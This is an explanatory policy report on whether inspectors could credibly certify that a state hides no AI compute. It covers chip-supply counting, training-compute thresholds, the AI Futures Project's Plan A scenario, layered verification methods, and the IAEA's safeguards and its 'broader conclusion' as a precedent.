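# Whether verifiers can credibly certify the absence of undeclared AI compute

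## What a certificate of absence would have to say

Compute means the specialized chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. It is undeclared if a state had a duty to report it under an agreement and did not. If states agreed to limit AI training, a verifier, perhaps an international inspectorate or a rival state's intelligence service, would have to tell governments whether a country was hiding compute. Nobody has issued such a certificate for AI because no agreement calls for one, but several research groups have drafted agreements that would need one. Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar question about uranium and plutonium.

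### Why rivals would want to know

Limits on AI training are usually limits on compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until researchers know how to build it safely. They focus mainly on controlling AI chips because the chips are expensive and specialized, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

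Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since restraining themselves alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Another state's secret program would put a compliant state at much the same disadvantage as an open refusal to sign, except that the compliant state would not know it was falling behind. In November 2026, President Trump described the stakes as "Whoever wins SI wins", quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

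No agreement in force at the end of November 2026 limited AI training in the United States or China, or required either country to declare its chips. The official texts in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that in September the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with that understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

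In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims, and they caution that the available methods vary in maturity. The goal of ensuring that a country has no hidden compute is hard to turn into such a claim.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors separately assess whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state declared everything.

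Suppose a government declares twelve data centers that hold 400,000 AI chips. Inspectors visit all twelve, count 400,000 chips and match the serial numbers against the declaration. They now have good grounds to call the declaration correct. But if the government also runs a thirteenth site, even careful inspections of the other twelve might not reveal it. To test whether the declaration is also complete, inspectors have to consider everywhere it doesn't list.

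Baker and colleagues divide the work on AI in nearly the same way. One goal is to check that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and the other is to check that there are no undeclared uses. A state could cheat on the second by running a forbidden job in a data center that inspectors know about without reporting it, or by keeping hidden data centers or a large number of chips scattered over many places. Only the hidden sites and scattered chips count as undeclared compute. Catching an unreported job requires monitoring known machines, for which Baker and colleagues propose tools such as security features in the chips and sensors attached to them. Those tools can't be used on a machine whose existence the verifier does not suspect.

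In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) further divide completeness by time. Verifiers must find the hidden chips that exist when the agreement begins and ensure that every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site. If they track new chips successfully, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of verification to fail as agreements try to cover smaller and smaller quantities of compute. Where it fails, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

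### Three statements a verifier might sign

AI chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Using this unit, a verifier could sign any of three statements about a country's undeclared compute.

Governments would most like a certificate to say that there is no undeclared AI compute, but nobody can observe that directly. An inspector can observe only particular things, such as that one hall held no AI chips on one morning. However many empty halls inspectors visit, a single undeclared hall full of chips elsewhere would make the statement false. To certify it, the verifier has to assume that the search covered every place that could hold the chips and that nobody moved them ahead of the inspectors. That assumption may be reasonable for a locked warehouse, but it is not for a large country, since, as Koopmanschap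 and Barten point out, 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

A verifier could also support the claim by showing that every chip ever made is now in a known place. This too is an inference, and it is only as reliable as the production and sales records it is based on.

A verifier could certify that it "found no indications of undeclared AI compute." This statement describes a search and its result, so it can be true even if a hidden data center is operating or the verifier hardly looked. Its value depends on where the inspectors could go, what records they saw, and the detection probability, which is how likely they were to find a hidden facility of a given size if there was one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, relies on wording of this kind.

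A certificate of absence would have to give a quantity and a degree of confidence: "There is at most X H100e of undeclared compute, with probability P." If X is 10,000 and P is 90%, the verifier judges that there is a 10% chance of more than 10,000 hidden H100e. "There is none" is the strongest version of this statement, with X at zero and P at 100%.

A careful verifier would give several pairs of numbers, with X rising as P rises, because a single pair doesn't show whether the remaining 10% might cover 12,000 chips or half a million. The verifier would also have to specify whether X refers to the country's whole hidden stock or to its largest hidden site, since the two differ if a state spreads its chips around. The verifier would have to fix a date and the kinds of chip that count; Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their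 analysis. P is a judgment that depends partly on how likely a secret program seemed before anyone searched, so two verifiers with the same evidence could honestly give different figures.

A government can compare what might be hidden with what would be dangerous only if the certificate states a limit, such as "no more than X undeclared chips." The government then has to work out what training runs that many chips could support.

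### Thresholds, and what a given number of chips can do

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. Frontier runs are so large that researchers write their totals as powers of ten. The number 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent means a run ten times larger. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors an activity. Some drafts also set thresholds in FLOP per second, which measures the speed of the hardware, not the size of a run.

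Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four leave the threshold open. The other four, all from 2025, give numerical thresholds: the proposal by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

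| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs at a threshold a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, so a hidden stock of chips that would be trivial under Aguirre's rules could be a serious breach under theirs. They would also prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

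The total FLOP of a run equals the number of chips, times the useful speed of each chip, times the seconds they run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a fair assumption is that about 40% of that speed is useful, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100e then does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100e needs the same 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

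A hidden program need not hurry, though, and a longer run needs fewer chips.

| Size of run | H100e needed to finish in 29 days | H100e needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | about 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | about 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | about 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | about 80,000 |

These figures depend on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of training runs by assuming that chips work at 50% of their capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit. On that assumption, an H100's useful speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the 29 days become about 12. A badly run cluster would take longer. The table is best read as accurate to within a factor of two or three.

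How much hidden compute a verifier must be able to rule out depends heavily on the threshold. The 100 H100e that fit in one container would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, after about nine and a half months. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheat would need about 80,000 H100e for a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of just 10,000 at about 10 megawatts. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could do 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. It is harder to say how much hidden compute would change the balance between rivals, because that also depends on what a state can do with a given number of FLOP, which changes as training methods improve.

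Koopmanschap and Barten come close to saying "at most X", though they give no probability. They estimate from production figures that on the order of a million AI chips are unaccounted for worldwide, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a million of them would do 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, enough to reach the highest ban threshold in any of the four proposals. Their own reasoning suggests that the bound is loose, since they think a state would find it difficult to conceal even 100,000 H100e in one facility, though they grant that nobody can rule this out with full confidence.

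People hold three views on whether a verifier could do better. Some think verifiers can bring X down to a useful size by counting the chips that a handful of factories produce and tracing where they go. Others take the IAEA as their model and think an institution with wide access can issue a qualified finding of "no indications" that governments can reasonably act on. Skeptics think no count or search can justify a certificate of absence, because a determined state could always hide some compute.

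## The case that counting chips can limit what is hidden

Only a few factories make AI chips. If a verifier knows how many chips they have produced, it can subtract the ones that inspectors have counted in declared data centers. The difference is the most that anyone could be hiding, and the verifier can calculate it without searching a whole country for hidden data centers.

The most detailed version of this method comes from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI progress. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China do not trust each other but agree to a "verified slowdown" of AI (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

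The optimists' main argument is that very few companies are involved in producing AI chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few firms can design the chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate than the makers of Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug that American law already controls closely, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them.

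Some people who doubt the rest of Plan A accept this part. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, expected the plan's limits on new algorithms to get bogged down in bureaucracy, but trusted governments far more to control chips, factories and chipmaking machines because those are physical objects. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and location of compute among the things governments could verify now or in the near future.

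### From the factory to the monitored site

The count begins with past production. In the first year of Plan A, described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), large data center owners and their suppliers, including the chip factories, publish their big purchases and sales. Analysts from many countries then compare the buyer's record of each sale with the seller's. If a factory reports delivering 500,000 chips to a designer and the designer reports receiving 450,000, the two companies have to explain the difference.

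The same records show where the chips went. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million, declare first. Within a year, analysts account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, which in the scenario is about 2,800 H100e. That cutoff is low for a plan of this scale, but it would not satisfy everyone. Scher and colleagues propose a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 2,800 H100s would pass in about ten days at the speed assumed earlier.

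Inspectors then have to check the declarations on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and install security cameras. The cameras are mainly to ensure that the chips stay there. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

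In the other, servers in several parts of the world estimate a chip's location by sending it messages and timing its replies. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometers from the server. Measurements from several servers narrow down its position. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem to be that anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to answer from a false location. The method also requires new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, but it would let a government show roughly where its chips are without admitting inspectors.

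A count covers a single day, and the owner could move the chips the next day. Under Plan A, both countries therefore move their chips into licensed data centers that the other side can audit. Alexander calls these "whitesites" and says the technology to monitor them would take one or two years to prepare. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists possible monitoring methods: resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of a data center's declared work at the agency's own facility.

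The last step is for auditors at the factories to check that each new chip goes to a monitored site. Without them, each year's production would add uncertainty to the total.

### What the subtraction proves

Suppose the records show that factories have made 20 million H100e. Owners prove that they scrapped 1 million, and inspectors count 18.7 million at declared sites. The other 300,000 H100e are the unaccounted-for stock, meaning chips that the verifier knows were made but whose owner or location it cannot establish. Some may be broken, lost or sitting in boxes. The verifier can still say, without searching for secret buildings, that hidden compute does not exceed 300,000 H100e.

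This is an advantage over a search, but the ceiling depends on an accurate production total. If the records understate production by 2%, another 400,000 H100e exist and the true ceiling is 700,000. The verifier subtracts one very large number from another, so a small error in either can exceed the remainder. Forged scrapping certificates or chips counted at two sites would also raise the true ceiling. Inspectors could prevent double counting by recording serial numbers and visiting sites at the same time. A secret factory would be a worse problem, because its chips would never enter the total.

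The ceiling is also a worldwide total. Any one country might hold all 300,000 missing chips, so without further evidence the verifier would have to put the same figure in every country's certificate. Sales records can help the verifier estimate how the missing chips are split among countries, since a chip that Nvidia sold to a company in Texas is less likely to be in China than one sold to a reseller in Southeast Asia. However, the records tend to end once chips reach resellers or smugglers.

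Verification would be easier if fewer countries had to take part. Scher and Thiergart suggest that export controls help by concentrating chips in a small number of countries. China would still have to let foreign auditors into SMIC, and the United States would have to let Chinese auditors into Intel. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have the political will for this, but acknowledge that monitoring compute may be politically difficult because of the access it requires.

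### Why track chips and not data centers

A verifier could put its effort into finding secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart give four reasons to concentrate on chips.

Hidden data centers may simply be hard to detect, whereas the chip count gives a number even if every search fails.

Advances in distributed training, which splits one training run among several locations, will let many data centers act as one. A state might spread a forbidden run over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, none of them conspicuous. A verifier looking for one enormous building would miss them all, but a verifier counting chips would still find 100,000 unaccounted for.

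Chips are also closer than buildings or power supplies to what an agreement is meant to control, since a large building with a heavy power supply could be a steel mill and an ordinary office could hold a rack of AI chips. Finally, the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. According to the scenario, as Hamamoto relays it, a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, produce new AI chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

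Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, and expect chip tracking to be the more reliable of the two. If monitoring exempted small data centers, a state could combine them through distributed training. They conclude that verifiers facing a capable government may need to monitor even relatively small sites. Each additional site makes inspections more expensive and a miscount more likely.

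### How much Plan A expects to miss

Plan A goes further than Scher and Thiergart by trying to estimate the remainder. In the scenario, analysts cannot trace about 1% of compute sales to a final location. Hamamoto attributes this mainly to smugglers who kept no record of their customers and chips that owners have retired. Satellite images later reveal about half of the missing chips in data centers. For the remaining 0.5%, both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of the first year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

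Alexander reports a slightly different figure in Astral Codex Ten, writing that the project estimates it could track down 98.5% of existing chips. He concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in audited sites. This does not follow if the 98.5% refers to the world's chips. If China held a tenth of the world's chips and the missing 1.5% were all in China, 15% of China's chips would be hidden.

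Smuggled chips are concentrated in this way. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects gives its most useful estimate for a certificate, which is how much of the world's AI compute China could divert before the United States obtained unambiguous evidence of a violation. If China began preparing a year before the deal, and both the Chinese diversion and the American enforcement were competent, the supplement puts the share between 0.1% and 1.4%, with 80% confidence. American officials might well have suspicions without such evidence.

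An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance that the true value is above its upper end. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, the year of the deal, so the upper end of 1.4% is 2.8 million. The estimate is therefore close to a certificate of the form "at most X, with probability P", because it implies a 90% chance that China would have at most about 2.8 million H100e if it tried to cheat. The lower end is 200,000 H100e. At the speed assumed earlier, that would still be enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months, and 2.8 million would take about ten days.

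Plan A can tolerate a remainder of this size because it predicts that a covert project would fall far behind the enormous monitored data centers and need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan does not depend on keeping hidden compute below a fixed FLOP threshold. An agreement that banned runs above 10²⁴ or even 10²⁷ FLOP everywhere would need a much lower ceiling on hidden compute than Plan A offers.

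Nearly all of these numbers are judgments about a deal that does not exist.

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% of existing chips located | What verifiers could find after a deal | AI Futures Project's estimate, as Astral Codex Ten reports it |
| About 1% of sales untraceable, half of it found later | Events in the first year of the deal | Part of the scenario's story |
| 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute | What China could divert with a year's preparation | The project's model, assuming competence on both sides |
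| Nearly 300,000 H100e | Diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025 | Evidence that Epoch AI gathered from indictments and investigative reporting |
| 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e | All chips smuggled to China through 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate, with 90% confidence |

Only the 300,000 figure comes directly from a record of cases, and that record includes only the cases that prosecutors and journalists found. The project's researchers call their covert-project model a best guess, say that team members had different intuitions about it, and list it as a subject for further research. The scenario is also more favorable to the verifier than the model is. Its hidden program has about 500,000 H100e, while the model's median was about 1.5 million when the scenario came out, before accounting for the chance of detection.

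### Finding the remainder through people

A verifier can learn from counting how many chips are missing, but not where they are. To reduce that number further, someone has to find the chips or learn that they do not exist. In response to the objection that countries would cheat on its proposed treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that supplier audits, satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers would together make a large covert project hard to hide.

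Baker and colleagues have worked out such a combination in more detail. They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could, if fully developed, provide evidence of compliance on its own:

- security features inside AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters, which help to check that a data center's declared work accounts for all the computing it did
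- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence, including spies, hacking and intercepted communications

The chip features, taps and sensors work only on known machines, but they help limit hidden compute by making it harder to remove declared chips unnoticed. To find a hidden site, the verifier needs someone who knows about it or an intelligence agency that discovers it, so the three layers that depend on people matter most here. Baker and colleagues describe all three as able to uncover any kind of violation, and add satellite images and public information as weaker supplements.

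People can also expose errors in the chip count. A warehouse worker might know that the company sold chips it had reported as scrapped, and a factory engineer might know about an unrecorded production run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and write that these methods could test claims about chip production, among other claims.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and most of the case for combining them depends on that. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden cluster has a 30% chance of exposure by a whistleblower, a 30% chance in interviews and a 50% chance by foreign intelligence. If these chances are independent, the cluster escapes all three methods with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%. Together the methods therefore have about a 75% chance of exposing it, compared with 50% for the best single method.

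A hidden cluster is more likely to escape detection if the methods fail for the same reason. A state might staff the cluster with a few hundred carefully chosen loyalists, who would neither inform on it nor give it away under questioning. If the interviews fail whenever the whistleblower program fails, they add nothing, and the cluster escapes with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews on how well the accomplices can lie. They rate the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and break into computers, so their chances depend less on the loyalty of the staff. However, their findings are harder for third parties to check, and a government that accused a rival on secret evidence might not persuade anyone else.

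The methods that depend on people are closest to ready. Whistleblower programs and interviews have precedents and need little new technology. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say much the same about the approaches they review, most of which need years of research. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on the chip count, inspectors with cameras, whistleblowers and interviews.

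The scheme is also less suited to small sites. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. They chose this scope partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Few people need to know about a cluster of a hundred chips in a shipping container, so whistleblowers and interviews are least likely to reveal the small sites that the strictest proposals would forbid.

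## The case for a finding of "no indications", as the IAEA makes it

Even a good chip count, backed by inspectors and whistleblowers, would leave some chips unexplained, and someone would have to decide what to tell governments about them. The IAEA has made similar decisions about uranium and plutonium for more than twenty years. Each year it certifies that some countries' declarations are complete as well as correct, which no other standing international body does.

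People who take the IAEA as a model for AI need to show only that governments could reasonably act on a finding of "no indications", even if inspectors could not find every hidden chip. Governments have been willing to act on such findings about nuclear material. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, some sanctions would have ended early if the IAEA had certified that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

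### Why checking declared material was not enough

Safeguards are the accounting rules and inspections the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA published the standard text in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Signatories accept safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" under their control. In practice this means uranium, thorium and plutonium, although the full rules apply only once the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

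The main method is material accountancy. For each accounting zone in a plant, inspectors compare the amount of material that should be there with the amount they measure. If a zone starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Measurement errors might easily explain a gap of 2 kg, but probably not one of 20 kg. The IAEA has to report the amount unaccounted for in each zone and the accuracy of that figure.

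Accountancy cannot reveal uranium that a state never entered in its books. The word "all" in the agreement covers that uranium too, and the governments that negotiated the text rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material that states reported. But for two decades the IAEA mostly inspected what states declared. In a paper for its 1989 general conference, the IAEA described its inspection goals as "mainly accountancy verification goals", which meant confirming that each facility's records were correct.

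After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq. The IAEA's yearly visits to Iraq's declared facilities had almost entirely missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

### What the Additional Protocol added

In the early 1990s the IAEA's Board of Governors, through which member states oversee the agency, confirmed that inspectors had to verify completeness as well as correctness. Inspectors could do some of this under existing agreements, for example by evaluating a country as a whole instead of one plant at a time, but they needed new legal rights for the rest. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement granting these rights, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which each state may choose to sign.

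A state with a protocol has to tell the IAEA about many activities that involve no nuclear material. In *Strengthening measures*, the IAEA lists research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. The Congressional Research Service (2017) also mentions imports of equipment for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, and the government's general ten-year plans for its nuclear industry.

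These declarations make a hidden program harder to explain away. A government that secretly built an enrichment plant would have to omit the workshop that made the parts, the imported equipment and the research behind it. Analysts could look for each omission by comparing the declarations with trade records, scientific articles or satellite images.

Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, training material from an American government laboratory, reproduces the rule that the IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state has declared under the protocol. The agency may visit nuclear sites "on a selective basis in order to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material". Elsewhere, inspectors usually need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve. They can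 also take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from surfaces, outside the declared locations.

None of this lets inspectors search wherever they like, so they need information about where to look. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA when the Iraqi program came to light, told the board in 1991 that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly for undeclared plants.

Supporters of the protocol expected it to discourage cheating as well as expose it. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article analysis of the protocol, American officials explained that a higher risk of early detection should deter states that might be tempted to start a secret weapons program. If so, the system could be useful even if inspectors missed some programs.

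### From "no indications" to "all nuclear material"

If a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can reach what it calls the broader conclusion. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the Secretariat, meaning the agency's staff, reported that for 74 states it had found:

- no sign that they had diverted declared material from peaceful uses
- no sign that they had secretly produced or processed material at declared sites
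- "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities"

The next sentence begins "On this basis" and ends with the conclusion that, for these states, "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

The findings cover what inspectors saw, but the IAEA in effect infers from "we found no indications" that "there is none" anywhere in the country, including places no inspector visited. That inference is reasonable only if the detection probability is high, and the IAEA does not publish a figure for it.

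The IAEA also does not attach an amount to the broader conclusion, although it has a unit for the amount of material that matters, the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb. A government therefore cannot tell from the conclusion whether inspectors would probably have noticed a small laboratory or only a full-sized plant. For declared material, by contrast, the IAEA has to calculate how much is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

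The IAEA can also find "no indication" when its inspectors have noticed something odd. It can draw the broader conclusion if it has found no indication that "in its judgement, would give rise to a safeguards concern", and its staff decide which oddities meet that standard.

The IAEA aims for "credible assurance" and does not present a finding of "no indications" as proof. Blix acknowledged in the 1990s that no safeguards system could provide absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities.

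Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA still looks for signs of undeclared material but considers itself unable to give credible assurance that there is none. It concludes only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The word "declared", in place of "all", limits the conclusion to the correctness of the state's declarations. Iran received this narrower conclusion for 2023, although the IAEA still had unanswered questions about undeclared nuclear material there.

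### How the IAEA evaluates a state

A team of inspectors and analysts evaluates each country using the state's own reports, inspection results and outside information such as news, scientific publications and material from other governments. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

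The team also works out how the country could obtain material for a weapon, which the IAEA calls acquisition path analysis. For example, a country with a research reactor but no enrichment plant could divert fuel from the reactor, or put undeclared uranium in it and separate the resulting plutonium in a hidden laboratory. It could also build a secret enrichment plant. For each path, analysts estimate what the country would have to build or acquire and how long this would take, then set goals for detecting those steps.

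Next, the analysts check whether the information is consistent. For the plutonium path, they might check that the reactor's operating history matches its fuel use, and that no one in the country has bought shielded equipment for handling radioactive material without a plausible purpose. If they find an inconsistency, they ask the government to explain it and may request a visit.

The IAEA requires its staff to address every anomaly and inconsistency, but they can close a question without getting an answer. For example, in 2022 the IAEA stopped pursuing a question about one undeclared Iranian site, partly because Iran had leveled it, but it still maintained that Iran had processed undeclared uranium there. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports both the decision to stop and the conclusion about the uranium.

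When the team finishes its evaluation, senior agency staff review it. The director general then includes the conclusions in a yearly report to the board.

Each broader conclusion covers one calendar year, so the IAEA has to draw a new one for the next. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the United Arab Emirates received one for a fourth consecutive year.

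After a finding of "no indications", the IAEA usually inspects a country's declared facilities less often, as it did in 70 states in 2023. It reasons that stolen fuel is less useful to a state with no hidden plant to process it. But if the IAEA missed a hidden plant, it would also relax its checks on the fuel that plant would need.

### Who has the conclusion, and how long it takes

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, with very different results.

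| Agreement in force in 2024 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
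| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | Nothing |
| Agreements covering particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreements (China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

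A total of 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The one state in neither of the first two rows had the outdated exemption, as a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows.

For 2025 the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Progress has been slow. In 2022, the IAEA had drawn the conclusion for 74 of the 134 states with both agreements. By 2025, four more states had both agreements, but only one more had the conclusion.

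An evaluation can take more than a decade. The United Arab Emirates brought its protocol into force in 2010 and first received the broader conclusion for 2022. Morocco did so in 2011 and first received the conclusion for 2024.

The delay need not mean that the IAEA suspects anything. The countries under evaluation in 2023 included Haiti and Cabo Verde. Some governments have no national system for tracking nuclear material, and others have an office without the staff or legal authority to answer the IAEA's questions. The agency's budget has also grown more slowly than the amount of material and the number of facilities it must inspect. Iraq and Libya were also under evaluation, and analysts presumably have more history to reconstruct in countries like these, which once had secret weapons programs.

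The IAEA has to renew the conclusion each year, so a state can lose it. Ukraine is the most likely recent case. In June 2026 the European Union regretted that the IAEA had "again" been unable to draw the conclusion for Ukraine. Circumstances beyond Ukraine's control had kept inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared. The agency had found nothing to suggest that Ukraine was pursuing weapons, and withheld the conclusion because it lacked access. In 2024 the number of states with the conclusion rose from 74 to 75, and Morocco was the only newcomer, so apparently no state lost it that year.

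States have also lost the narrower finding about declared material. The IAEA made that finding for Iran for 2023, but for 2025 it could not draw any conclusion about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities.

The IAEA's willingness to withhold conclusions makes those it issues more credible, but the agency has not always been so strict. Since the 1970s, states with little or no nuclear material have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspections and reporting. Under the original version, a state did not even have to report what material it had at the start. In 2005 the board judged this version a weakness in the safeguards system and revised it. Yet for 2023 the IAEA concluded that declared material in 21 states with the old version, including Saudi Arabia, had remained in peaceful activities, while acknowledging in the same statement that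 the old text significantly affected its ability to draw a credible conclusion. It stopped drawing conclusions for such states the following year.

### The dispute over judging states as a whole

Under the older system, inspectors followed much the same checklist at every plant of a given type in every country. The IAEA has gradually replaced this with the state-level concept, under which it sets goals for each country and assigns inspectors according to the paths that country could take to a weapon. By the end of 2023 it had written such plans for 135 states with comprehensive agreements. Those states held 97% of all nuclear material under safeguards in states with such agreements.

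Russia and several other governments objected as the Secretariat extended the concept in the early 2010s. They called it subjective because agency staff would decide which countries deserved more scrutiny, for reasons governments could not easily check. Some of the evidence might come from a rival's intelligence service. They also feared discrimination, since two countries with identical reactors could receive different numbers of inspections.

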